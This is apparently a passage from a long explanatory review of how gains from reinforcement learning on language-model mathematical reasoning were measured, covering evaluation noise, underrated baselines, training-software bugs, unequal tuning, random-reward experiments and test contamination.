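
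Open-RS1 beat R1-Distill by 0.2 points on AIME'24. With ten runs of each model, evaluation noise alone gives that difference a 95% interval of about −4.6 to 5.0 points. The interval excludes the gain that the developers reported but is compatible with a true gain of 3 points, so the comparison can't show that the Open-RS training did nothing.

### Working through the DeepScaleR comparison

DeepScaleR averaged 8.3 points more than R1-Distill on AIME'24. With one run of each model, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.8² + 6.6²), or 8.2 points, so the gain would be about one standard error. R1-Distill would come out ahead in roughly 15% of such comparisons. Ten runs of each model divide the standard error by √10, reducing it to 2.6 points, so the same gain is a little over three standard errors. The likelihood ratio favouring a true gain of 8.3 points over no gain is only 1.7 to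 1 for a single pair of runs with this result, but about 175 to 1 for ten pairs.

This counts only evaluation noise, so it shows only whether DeepScaleR is better than R1-Distill on these 30 problems. To allow for the choice of problems, Hochlehnert and colleagues added paired tests across questions to the published version. The 8.3-point gain on AIME'24 did not reach their threshold of p < .01. A gain that comes mostly from a handful of problems can easily fail such a test, because another set of 30 might not contain problems of that kind. On MATH500, Wang typically found that the choice of problems contributed up to half as much error as a single pair of runs. If it contributes half as much here, the standard error with ten runs is about 4.8 points, and the gain is 1.7 standard errors.

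The other benchmarks show that DeepScaleR is a better model than R1-Distill, though by less than its developers reported. It gained 8.0 points on AIME'25, 2.9 on MATH500 and 3.1 on OlympiadBench, all with p < .001. The gain on MATH500 is about a third of the gain on AIME'24, but it is better evidence. Because DeepScaleR came from one training run, these results are much weaker evidence about the training recipe.

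A chart on the first page of the study uses a cruder comparison. It sets the re-tested gains of several models beside the range of scores that R1-Distill reached under different seeds and settings. The gains lie inside that range, so according to the caption, the methods do not significantly outperform the baseline. But an average of ten runs should be compared with the spread of other ten-run averages, which is about a third as wide as the spread of single runs. By the chart's standard, even DeepScaleR would count as a failure, though the study identifies it as the one early R1-Distill descendant with robust gains.

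### Which gains held up

The April version covered nine models made by training the small R1-Distill with reinforcement learning and found robust gains only in DeepScaleR. The published version adds newer models that did better. Nemotron-RR, which NVIDIA researchers trained with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning, gained 19.6 points on AIME'24 and was significantly better on all six benchmarks. Among models with 7 billion weights, Skywork-OR1 improved significantly on both AIME'24 (from 52.3 to 60.7) and AIME'25 (from 39.0 to 49.7).

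Reinforcement learning produced larger gains when it started from base models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba trained on a great deal of mathematics, scored 64.3 on MATH500. Three models trained from it, SimpleRL-Zoo, LIMR and Oat-Zero, scored 76.9, 76.5 and 79.4. All three also improved significantly on Minerva and OlympiadBench. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 82.9 on MATH500, so Hochlehnert and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning added much that ordinary instruction tuning would not. (On OlympiadBench, Oat-Zero was slightly ahead of Alibaba's version, 43.8 to 41.3.)

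The study treats Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained from the general 7-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-7B, as the exception. In the study's table, it beat the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B on five of six benchmarks, including AIME'24 (19.7 to 12.3) and MATH500 (83.9 to 77.3), but lost on Minerva (31.6 to 34.9), although the text claims it won on all six. Its gain over the base model on AIME'24 also shrank from 16.4 points in the April version of the study to 11.7 in the published one, because the base model's score rose from 3.3 to 8.0 while its own stayed the same. Neither of its AIME gains reached p < .01 in the paired tests, but its 24-point gain on MATH500 easily did, as did its gains on AMC'23, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

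The largest gain from reinforcement learning was in a bigger model. DAPO, trained from a base model with 32 billion weights, went from 8.0 to 43.0 on AIME'24 and from 2.3 to 32.3 on AIME'25, gains large enough to be clear without a sensitive test.

Supervised fine-tuning worked best in the study. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 12.3 points on AIME'24. Of the models fine-tuned from it, OpenThinker scored 30.5, OpenR1 48.3 and OpenThinker3 66.7. All three also improved greatly on AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces is the mature method, and that reinforcement learning offers modest gains at best.

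The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it looks because the two methods mostly had different starting points. R1-Distill had already learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger model before reinforcement learning began, while the Qwen models first learned from such reasoning during fine-tuning. When the starting points match, the ranking can reverse. Light-R1, fine-tuned from the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill, scored 53.0 on AIME'24, against 52.3 for its starting model, and had no significant gain on any benchmark. Skywork-OR1, trained from the same starting model with reinforcement learning, gained 8.4 points. Much of the apparent difference between the methods may come from how much the starting model had left to learn.

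The success of fine-tuning also has limited relevance to claims of self-improvement, because OpenThinker and its successors learned from solutions that stronger models had written. Their results show that distillation works and that its gains survive a re-test, but the models did not improve through their own activity.

### Smaller gains on AIME'25

AIME'25 consists of 30 problems from the 2025 contest, which took place after the release of the Qwen2.5 models. Several models that had improved on AIME'24 improved less on AIME'25, or not at all. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as overfitting, meaning that the models' training, or their developers' choices, had become too specific to AIME'24 and similar problems.

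Lower scores on AIME'25 alone are not evidence of this, because the test was also harder for models without any reinforcement learning. R1-Distill dropped from 28.7 to 22.3, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 20.7 to 8.7. A better test is whether reinforcement learning produced smaller gains on AIME'25. Across ten reinforcement-learning models based on the small R1-Distill, leaving out two whose developers were mainly trying to shorten the answers, the average gain was about 6 points on AIME'24 and 4 on AIME'25. All ten gains are measured against the same two baseline scores, each with an error of about 1.6 points from ten runs, so a modest error in either baseline would shift the average gain on that test.

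Individual cases in this group are no clearer. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on AIME'24, which was significant, and 4.2 on AIME'25, which was not, but these results don't establish that the gain failed to carry over. The two gains differ by 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.9 from evaluation noise alone. AIME'25's harder problems would also shrink the gain somewhat. If FastCuRL's training had raised the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on both tests, its expected gain on AIME'25 would have been 6.6 points, not far above the observed 4.2.

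Models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B give much better evidence that something was different about AIME'24. LIMR gained 10.0 points on AIME'24 but lost 0.9 on AIME'25, and Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on AIME'24 but only 0.1 on AIME'25. The differences between the gains on the two tests are about five standard errors for LIMR and three for Oat-Zero, so evaluation noise doesn't explain them. Difficulty doesn't explain them either. If LIMR's odds of answering correctly had improved as much on AIME'25 as on AIME'24, its score there would have risen from 8.7 to about 14, but it fell to 7.8.

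Even here, overfitting during reinforcement learning is only one possible explanation. The base model's data may also have been contaminated, since the AIME'24 problems were public before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, and the later training may have made the model better at recalling the solutions. Or AIME'24 may have happened to contain more problems of the kind these training sets cover, which is quite possible with 30 problems per test. In any of these cases, gains that large on one test and absent from the other are poor evidence of better reasoning.

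Reinforcement learning does not always produce this pattern. DeepScaleR's gains on AIME'24 and AIME'25 were nearly equal, and DAPO gained 35.0 and 30.0 points. Fine-tuned models also kept most of their gains on AIME'25. OpenThinker improved by 18.2 and 18.7 points, and OpenThinker2 by 40.7 and 33.7.

### Corrections and later use

The version of the study published at COLM 2025, a conference on language models, changed more than the recommended number of runs. The April version reported that OpenThinker2 scored only 81.6 on MATH500, well below the 88.3 of its predecessor, OpenThinker, and cited this as a sign that its developers had chosen training data to suit particular benchmarks. In the published table, OpenThinker2 scores 94.4 on MATH500 and is ahead of OpenThinker on all six benchmarks, but the text still includes the accusation of overfitting.

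Some researchers had suspected that training for reasoning makes a model's answers less varied, so that pass@1 rises while pass@k for large k falls. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no support for this in April, but in October they reversed this finding too. They reported the pattern in DeepScaleR and FastCuRL on AIME'25, Minerva and OlympiadBench, where R1-Distill was more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. They did not find it in fine-tuned models. If this is right, part of DeepScaleR's genuine gain in pass@1 comes from more reliably solving problems that R1-Distill could already solve occasionally.

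Re-tests can contain mistakes too, and other people could find the ones here because the team had released its code, prompts and model outputs. The developers of the re-tested models do not appear to have published a detailed rebuttal. Some later critics, including Chen, Zhang and colleagues in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025, revised May 2026), argue that current benchmarks are inadequate for judging progress in reinforcement learning for language models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu used the re-tested scores as reference values to check the starting scores in other reinforcement learning papers. Prabhu also worked on the re-test.

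## Gains measured against a starting model that was scored or trained wrongly

A gain is the difference between two scores, so underrating the baseline inflates the gain. Running more evaluation seeds does not fix this. If a bad test set-up lowers the baseline's score by 15 points, it does so by about the same amount in every run, and averaging only makes the wrong figure look more precise. The same is true if faulty software trained the baseline badly. Two groups of researchers have argued that errors like these explain gains that well-known papers reported in 2025.

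### Seven popular papers and their starting scores

In the spring of 2025, a series of papers reported that language models became much better at reasoning after reinforcement learning with very little information about which answers were right. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu took seven popular papers and compared the score each gave for the untrained model with the score in Alibaba's official releases or in the standardised re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers' starting scores were much lower. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a better test.

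One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), rewarded answers at random and still reported large gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three competing explanations for this. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained on a single problem over and over. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed VeriFree, which has no program to mark answers and instead rewards reasoning that makes the model more likely to produce the known correct answer.

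The remaining four papers used no correct answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) rewarded the model for agreeing with its own majority vote, a method called SRT. The other three rewarded the model for being confident: *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), whose method is called Intuitor; *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), whose method is called RENT; and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization*. The suspected fault in the last paper was that the baseline was tested at a very low temperature, according to a summary of the critique by Baobao Algorithm Notes, *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*.

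The table gives scores for the other six. The scores measured elsewhere come from Hochlehnert's re-test. Dashes mark missing figures. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam in 14 subject areas.

| Method | Model and test | Start as reported | Start measured elsewhere | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 |
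| One training problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 51.0 | 64.3 | 79.2 |
| One training problem | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 36.0 | – | 73.6 |
| One training problem | R1-Distill, MATH500 | 71.0 | 84.9 | 80.0 |
| RENT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 88.2 |
| Intuitor | Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 67.3 | – | 79.2 |
| Intuitor | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.2 | – | 71.1 |
| VeriFree | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | – | 46.9 |
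| SRT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of AIME'24, AIME'25 and AMC | – | 20.7 (AIME'24), 8.7 (AIME'25) | about double the start |

With a starting score of 64.3, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5. R1-Distill's score after training on one problem (80.0) is lower than its score before training in Hochlehnert's test (84.9). Intuitor's starting score of 0.2 can't measure what the 1.5-billion-weight model knew about school mathematics, and Zhao and colleagues note that this model originally produced repetitive text.

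Prabhudesai and colleagues write that models such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B often started at "zero or near zero" because they did not follow instructions, and that training therefore gave them a large boost. The figures in the RENT row come from a separate comparison in the same paper, where the model starts at 83.4, in agreement with the re-test, and gains 4.8 points.

### How a bad test lowers the baseline

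A model that can solve a problem may still get no credit. If the prompt is in a format the model never learned, the model may produce irrelevant text or start a new problem instead of answering. The parser, which extracts the final answer from the text, may accept only answers in a LaTeX box and mark an answer in plain words as wrong. At an unsuitable temperature, the model makes random errors or repeats itself until it reaches the token limit. A low token limit also cuts off long solutions before they reach an answer.

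Reinforcement learning can fix these problems without teaching the model any mathematics. It rewards only attempts that the parser can process, so the model soon learns to finish in time and put its answer in the expected place. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems but puts its answer in a box only 60% of the time, regardless of whether it is right. Its score is 0.6 × 70, or 42. If training teaches it to use the box every time, it scores 70, a gain of 28 points with no improvement in reasoning. Training for confidence can also produce a gain when the temperature is unsuitable, because a very confident model writes much the same text at any temperature and so loses fewer points than the baseline.

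The best evidence that this happens comes from one of the criticised papers, in which Wang and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B boxed its answer on only 60% of MATH500 problems. Training it on about 1,200 problems with a reward for any answer the parser could read, right or wrong, raised its score from 36.0 to 65.0. With a reward for correct answers, it reached 73.6. Learning the format would therefore be enough to produce 29 of the 37.6 points gained.

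The remaining 8.6 points are probably a real improvement. The difference is about three standard errors on 500 questions, and it was larger on Minerva, where the model scored 32.4 with the reward for correct answers and 17.6 with the format reward. However, Wang and colleagues reported the version of each trained model that had the best average on the test benchmarks. This raises the trained models' scores a little relative to the untrained model, which has only one version.

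The parser did not cause the low score in this case. Wang and colleagues had another language model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere, boxed or not. The untrained model scored 35.8 by this method, almost the same as the parser's 36.0, so responses without a box usually lacked the correct answer too. The model could solve many of these problems but did not do so with that prompt.

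A better prompt can bring out much of this ability without any training. When Wang and colleagues put their single training problem and a solution to it into the prompt as a worked example, the untrained 7-billion-weight model's score on MATH500 rose from 51.0 to 75.4. Training on the same problem instead raised it to 79.2. The 1.5-billion-weight model scored 59.0 with the worked example and 72.8 with training, so training's advantage over the worked example was much larger for that model. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that even meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained 7-billion-weight model's score by 19.4 points compared with Alibaba's default prompt. Adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." raised it by 15.0.

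Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for including a box in its response. This raised its score by 16.4 points to 65.8, almost exactly what the same model scored in the re-test before any training.

Prabhudesai and colleagues ran the same kind of control for RENT on six models and five benchmarks, and RENT beat the format reward in 25 of the 30 comparisons. The share of the gain due to formatting varied by model. On MATH500, the format reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct from 83.4 to 87.3, and RENT raised it to 88.2. For the general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the format reward raised the score from 76.2 to 77.4, and RENT raised it to 82.3. They conclude that the models did learn to reason better. However, on every benchmark except GSM8K, they trained each model on the test questions, though without the answers. On GSM8K, which has separate training questions, RENT beat the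 format reward by more than one point for only one of the six models, Mistral-7B. Most of the others already scored above 85 there before training, so they had little room to improve.

The same paper includes a test of random rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that already followed formatting instructions well. Random rewards raised its average over the five benchmarks from 50.2 to 52.8, the same gain as the format reward produced. RENT raised it to 57.7.

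*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists further ways a comparison can favour the trained model. The trained model may get a larger budget than the baseline, such as longer answers or more attempts. It may also have learned to guess where the baseline declined to answer, which raises its score if wrong answers aren't penalised.

### Would a better test raise both scores?

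In the online discussion of the critique, a commenter defended the starting score of about 49 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B by noting that Alibaba's report gives the model only 55.4, even with four worked examples in the prompt. The critics replied that 55.4 is the score on the full MATH test set, not MATH500, and that other papers had measured about 64 on MATH500. SimpleRL-Zoo reported 63.6 and Absolute Zero 64.8, close to Hochlehnert's 64.3.

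The first half of this reply is weak. MATH500 is a random sample of 500 problems from the 5,000 in the full test set. A model that scores 55.4 on the full set should score within about 4 points of that on the sample, 19 times out of 20. The difference between 55.4 and 64 must therefore come mostly from the prompts and settings, not the choice of questions. Alibaba's own figure is nearer to 49.4 than to 64.3, but three separate measurements near 64 show that the untrained model could reach that score. A claim that training improved the model's reasoning should be measured against what it could already do.

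The commenter's other, more serious objection was that the critics had corrected the score before training but not the score after it. A better test might add 15 points to both scores, in which case random rewards would take the model from about 64 to 86, as large a gain as before. Or it might add 15 points only to the untrained model's score, leaving a gain of about 6. To find out, someone would have to run both models through the same test. The critics agreed, but as far as they knew, none of the papers had released the trained weights. They asked researchers to publish weights and the model's answer to each question in future.

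In Hochlehnert's re-test, the three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards scored 76.5 to 79.4 on MATH500. Shao and colleagues' own model with correct rewards gained about 29 points, which puts it at about 78 in their test. If the better test added 15 points to trained models as well, the three models in the re-test should have scored above 90, unless their training was much worse. The better test therefore seems to help mostly the untrained model, as one would expect if training had already fixed the format. This evidence suggests that correct rewards are worth 12 to 15 points on MATH500, about half of what Shao and colleagues reported.

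The chip company Graphcore's research group reviewed the paper in *Spurious Rewards* and reached similar estimates by subtracting 15 points from every gain. This leaves about 15 points for correct rewards, 10 for rewarding only wrong answers, 5 for random rewards and nothing for the format reward. These figures all depend on the assumption that the commenter questioned. The paper's team maintains that its results hold with several different prompts.

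After the exchange, the commenter suggested that the critique showed that the papers had too little evidence for their conclusions, not that the conclusions were wrong. This reading is right, and Chandak and colleagues wrote that it was not clear how large the improvements were. Models are now available for at least two of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* and the study that trained on one problem, so researchers can run the missing test on those.

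Some claims in the seven papers don't depend on the starting score. Zhao and colleagues mainly wanted to show that Intuitor, which uses no correct answers, does about as well as ordinary RLVR. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B reached 79.2 with Intuitor and 82.6 with RLVR. Zhou and colleagues compared VeriFree, which scored 46.9 on MMLU-Pro, with training that uses a second language model to mark answers, which scored 47.0. If the untrained model could have done better with another prompt, both methods taught it less than it seemed, but the comparison is still informative.

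### Two software bugs and the mixed-policy methods

A baseline that has itself been trained can also be too weak for another reason, one that changing the prompt won't reveal. Developers usually train reasoning models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on solutions written by a stronger model, and then with reinforcement learning. Several groups have proposed mixed-policy methods, which combine the two in a single stage. They argue that reinforcement learning alone teaches a model little about problems it never solves, and that SFT alone doesn't develop the model's own reasoning. If expert solutions are available during reinforcement learning, the model can learn from them when its own attempts fail.

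Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) examined five of these methods in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*. LUFFY adds an expert solution to each group of the model's own attempts, and ReLIFT switches to SFT for problems the model can't solve. SRFT combines SFT and reinforcement learning in every batch. Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution and has it write the rest. HPT uses SFT on a problem when all attempts at it fail, and reinforcement learning otherwise. The papers on all five methods had reported better results than SFT or SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin and colleagues found two bugs in the software behind the SFT baselines.

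The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used program for training large models. A batch of examples is often too large for a graphics processor's memory, so the software processes it in smaller groups. For each group it computes a gradient, which indicates how every weight should change, and it should add up these gradients before updating the model. To save more memory, users can move the updating step to the computer's main processor. When they did, DeepSpeed sent only the first group's gradient to that step and silently dropped the rest.

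Suppose a batch of 64 solutions is split into four groups, and the gradients for one weight are 0.2, 0.6, −0.1 and 0.5. The total should be 1.2, but the faulty version of DeepSpeed would use only the first group's 0.2, so the other 48 solutions would have no influence on the model. Training ran without an error message, and the bug remained from September 2024 until Limozin and colleagues submitted a correction.

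The other bug was in OpenRLHF, a training package that several of these projects used with DeepSpeed. SFT should give every token of the example solutions the same weight. OpenRLHF instead averaged the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) within each small group of solutions, then averaged those averages. If one group has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, the correct average is (100 × 2.0 + 900 × 1.0)/1000, or 1.1. OpenRLHF's method gives (2.0 + 1.0)/2, or 1.5, and counts each token in the short group nine times as much as one in the long group. The method came from the first stage of language model training, where all groups have the same number of tokens and the two calculations agree.

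Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT three times for each combination of fixes and averaged the scores over six benchmarks. The average was 48.3 with both bugs, 49.1 with only the OpenRLHF bug fixed, 53.4 with only the DeepSpeed bug fixed, and 54.0 with both fixed. A separate training package without either bug gave 53.8. The standard deviations between training seeds were below one point, so seed variation can't explain the 5.7-point gain from fixing both bugs. The OpenRLHF fix added 0.8 points on its own and 0.6 after the DeepSpeed fix, and with three runs per setting, neither gain is clearly larger than the variation between seeds.

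The mixed-policy methods ran on software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the DeepSpeed bug lowered only the baselines. More training seeds would not have exposed the bug, because the new methods really did outperform the badly trained baselines. The similar gains reported in five papers are also much closer to one piece of evidence than to five, because the papers shared this error. Prefix-RFT took its SFT baselines directly from the LUFFY paper, and others followed the same set-up.

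This is how the corrected baselines compare with the five methods. The mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks for Qwen and five for Llama, and the "other subjects" are three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT then RL, corrected | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
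| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

In mathematics, SFT followed by reinforcement learning beats the best mixed-policy method by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. SRFT is still ahead on the other subjects. Limozin and colleagues attribute the larger gap on Llama to its lack of mathematical training. Without SFT first, Llama solved so few problems that reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reward.

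Limozin and colleagues re-ran LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, but copied the scores of SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT from the original papers. The table shows LUFFY's published Qwen scores. In the re-run it scored only 46.3 in mathematics, so published and re-run scores can differ by as much as the 3.8-point lead. On Llama, the three copied results also used a simpler prompt, which could account for some of the 22-point gap there, but hardly all of it.

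The full SFT-then-RL training also takes roughly twice as much computation as LUFFY, by the paper's estimation method. But a shortened version, with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, used little more than half of LUFFY's computation and still averaged 55.6 in mathematics, 2.4 points more than SRFT. This result is better evidence for the standard method than the headline score. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) had also found that SFT followed by reinforcement learning works better than mixing the two.

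Limozin and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They trained only two modest-sized models, and only on mathematics. They could not confirm that the bugs affected the baselines for ReLIFT and HPT, because neither project had published its full SFT settings. They also did not test whether a mixed-policy stage would help a model that had already had correct SFT. The papers that proposed these methods did not test this either, because they presented the methods as a replacement for the two-stage process. The results invalidate the published comparisons, but mixed-policy training may still be useful.

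### Unequal tuning

The SRFT baseline was weak even without a software bug. Its developers trained it with a learning rate, the setting that controls how much each update changes the weights, ten times lower than the one the LUFFY and ReLIFT teams used. They also used a different batch size and learning-rate schedule. When Limozin and colleagues repeated SFT with SRFT's baseline settings, the model averaged 48.3 on six benchmarks. With the LUFFY and ReLIFT settings it averaged 53.8. The poor settings had lowered the score by as much as the two bugs did. SRFT itself scored 55.9, so better baseline settings cut its lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

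This can easily happen without any intention to mislead. Researchers spend months on their own method and try many settings for it, but often run the baseline with settings from an earlier paper or the software's defaults. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the score of each varies between reasonable settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. A team that reports the best of ten settings for its own method and tries only one for the baseline will find an advantage of about 3 points on average. Unlike an advantage from a lucky evaluation seed, this one can survive a re-test of the finished models, because the tuned model really is better, but the advantage comes from the extra tuning rather than the new method.

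Researchers can also make a gain look larger by choosing a weak baseline. In next-chunk reasoning RL, a model reads textbooks and worked solutions and gets a reward when its own reasoning helps it predict the next passage. Earlier evaluations mostly compared this method with conventional SFT. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* reports that SFT on a mixture of reasoning texts is more efficient and more accurate than next-chunk RL.

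Critics can make the opposite mistake and tune only the baseline. Chandak and colleagues call worked examples in the prompt a "no-cost baseline" that any trained model should beat. But Wang and colleagues picked their successful example out of 1,209 problems using the results of an earlier reinforcement learning run. It raised the untrained 7-billion-weight model's average over six benchmarks from 22.4 to 37.4. Alibaba's four standard examples lowered the average from 22.4 to 21.7. A critic who searches for the best prompt for the untrained model should do the same for the trained one.

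## Training with random or wrong rewards

Even with the right starting score, a gain after training doesn't show that the model learned from the rewards. Researchers can test this by training a second copy of the model in the same way, but tossing a coin to decide which answers to reward. The coin toss carries no information about which answers are right, so any gain this copy makes must have another cause. Shao and colleagues ran this experiment in *Spurious Rewards*, and the copy rewarded by coin toss gained nearly three quarters as much as the copy rewarded for correct answers.

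### Five kinds of reward

Shao and colleagues mainly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular algorithm for RLVR. The model wrote 16 answers to each training problem, and each answer got a reward of 1 or 0. The correct reward gave a 1 to answers that matched the known solution, and the majority-vote reward gave a 1 to answers that matched the model's most common answer before training. The format reward gave a 1 to any answer with something in a LaTeX box, and the random reward gave each answer a 1 with a probability of one half. For the incorrect reward, they kept only the problems on which the majority vote was wrong, and gave a 1 to answers that matched the wrong vote.

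These are the gains on MATH500, from a starting score of 49.4:

| Reward | Gain after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Random | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| Format | 22.0 | 13.8 |

The first release gave slightly different gains of 28.8 points for correct rewards, 24.6 for incorrect and 16.4 for format. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues still report gains of 29.1 points for correct rewards and 21.4 for random ones. The ranking of the bad rewards depends on when training stops, as the format reward was 6.4 points ahead of the random one after 150 steps and 7.6 behind after 300. The probability of a random reward mattered less, since values of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 all eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points.

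Chandak and colleagues dispute the starting score of 49.4, but this matters less for comparing the rewards than for measuring the size of the gains. If the starting score is too low, all five gains are too large by the same amount, and the difference between correct and random rewards is still 7.7 points.

The bad rewards raised scores much less on newer problems. On AIME'24, the random, incorrect and format rewards each added about 10 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME'25, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

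Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight other models. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with correct rewards. Meta's Llama models gained little or got worse with bad rewards.

### Why random rewards change a model at all

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the 16 answers to the same problem. It makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. Random rewards can't help just because most of the rewarded answers happen to be right, since most of the penalised answers are then right too and the effects on the model cancel on average.

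Oertell, Zhan and colleagues therefore expected random rewards to produce a flat training curve, averaged over training seeds, and used them to test four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With RLOO and REBEL, which stay close to the theoretically correct update, the score stayed flat under random rewards and rose only under correct ones. With PPO and GRPO, which approximate that update more loosely, random rewards changed the score considerably. Under GRPO, it rose with one training seed and fell with another.

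One of these shortcuts is clipping. GRPO makes several updates from the same batch of answers. To keep the model from changing too much, it stops pushing a token's probability up or down once the probability has moved more than 20% from its old value in that direction. This limit is much looser for tokens that were already likely. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the upper limit is 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, it is 1.02, so clipping never stops the probability from rising, because no probability can exceed 1.

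Oertell and colleagues found the same bias in a problem that involves no language model. They used a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two slot machines, and made both machines pay equally well on average, so there was nothing to learn. GRPO still drifted towards whichever machine it had been more likely to choose at the start, while REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this type, developed no preference.

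A simplified calculation shows how clipping can cause this drift. Suppose the program chooses arm A 85% of the time and arm B 15%. By chance, the rewards favour B in one batch and A in the next, each time by enough to reach the clipping limit. B's probability rises to 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18, then falls to 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.144, so it ends lower than it started even though each arm was favoured once. After 20 such pairs of batches, B's probability is about 0.07.

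Researchers disagree about whether clipping is strong enough to explain the gains on MATH500. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways, the average gain from random rewards disappeared. Two of these methods also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which alone could have prevented a gain. The third, deleting the clipping step from the code, made training so erratic that some runs still reached high scores.

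Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derived an upper limit on the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect is too weak to serve as a learning signal. In their view, clipping makes a model's answers less varied, which does not in itself make them better. They think the model's accuracy matters more, because an accurate model gives few wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. Random rewards therefore do it less damage and are more likely to help. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen model.

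Chance is probably also part of the explanation. Random updates cancel out across many training runs, but a single run can drift far in either direction, as the two GRPO seeds did.

### Habits the model already had

Whatever moves the model, its score rises only if the behaviour that becomes more common also leads to right answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Shao and colleagues point to a habit they call code reasoning. The model writes a Python program as part of its solution and then, since it cannot run the program, predicts the output itself. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH500 answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. (A table in the same paper gives 35.0% for the others, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4.)

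Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, this shift would have raised the score by about 10 points, to 59.5. That is a little under half of the measured gain, so the model must also have improved in some other way.

Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, had the opposite problem. It used code in 92% of its answers but was right more often without it (61.5% of the time, against 39.9% with code). About 94% of its gain came from problems on which it stopped using code.

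These are correlations, so Shao and colleagues also manipulated the model's use of Python directly. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for writing the word "python", more than 99% of its answers contained code within 20 steps, and its score rose at least as much as when they prompted it to use Python. When they withheld the reward from answers containing Python, the format reward no longer helped. The incorrect reward still worked as well as before on MATH500, but less well on AMC and AIME. Code reasoning is therefore one of several behaviors that can raise the model's score, and rewarding the model for not repeating itself also raised it.

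### Memorised test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the model's training data included the test questions. They gave models the first part of each question and had them generate the rest. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question exactly, with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?", and gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question about divisors.

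The table shows how often two models, given the first 60% of a question, reproduced the rest word for word. The LiveMathBench version used here has 100 problems and dates from May 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME'24 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME'25 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% |

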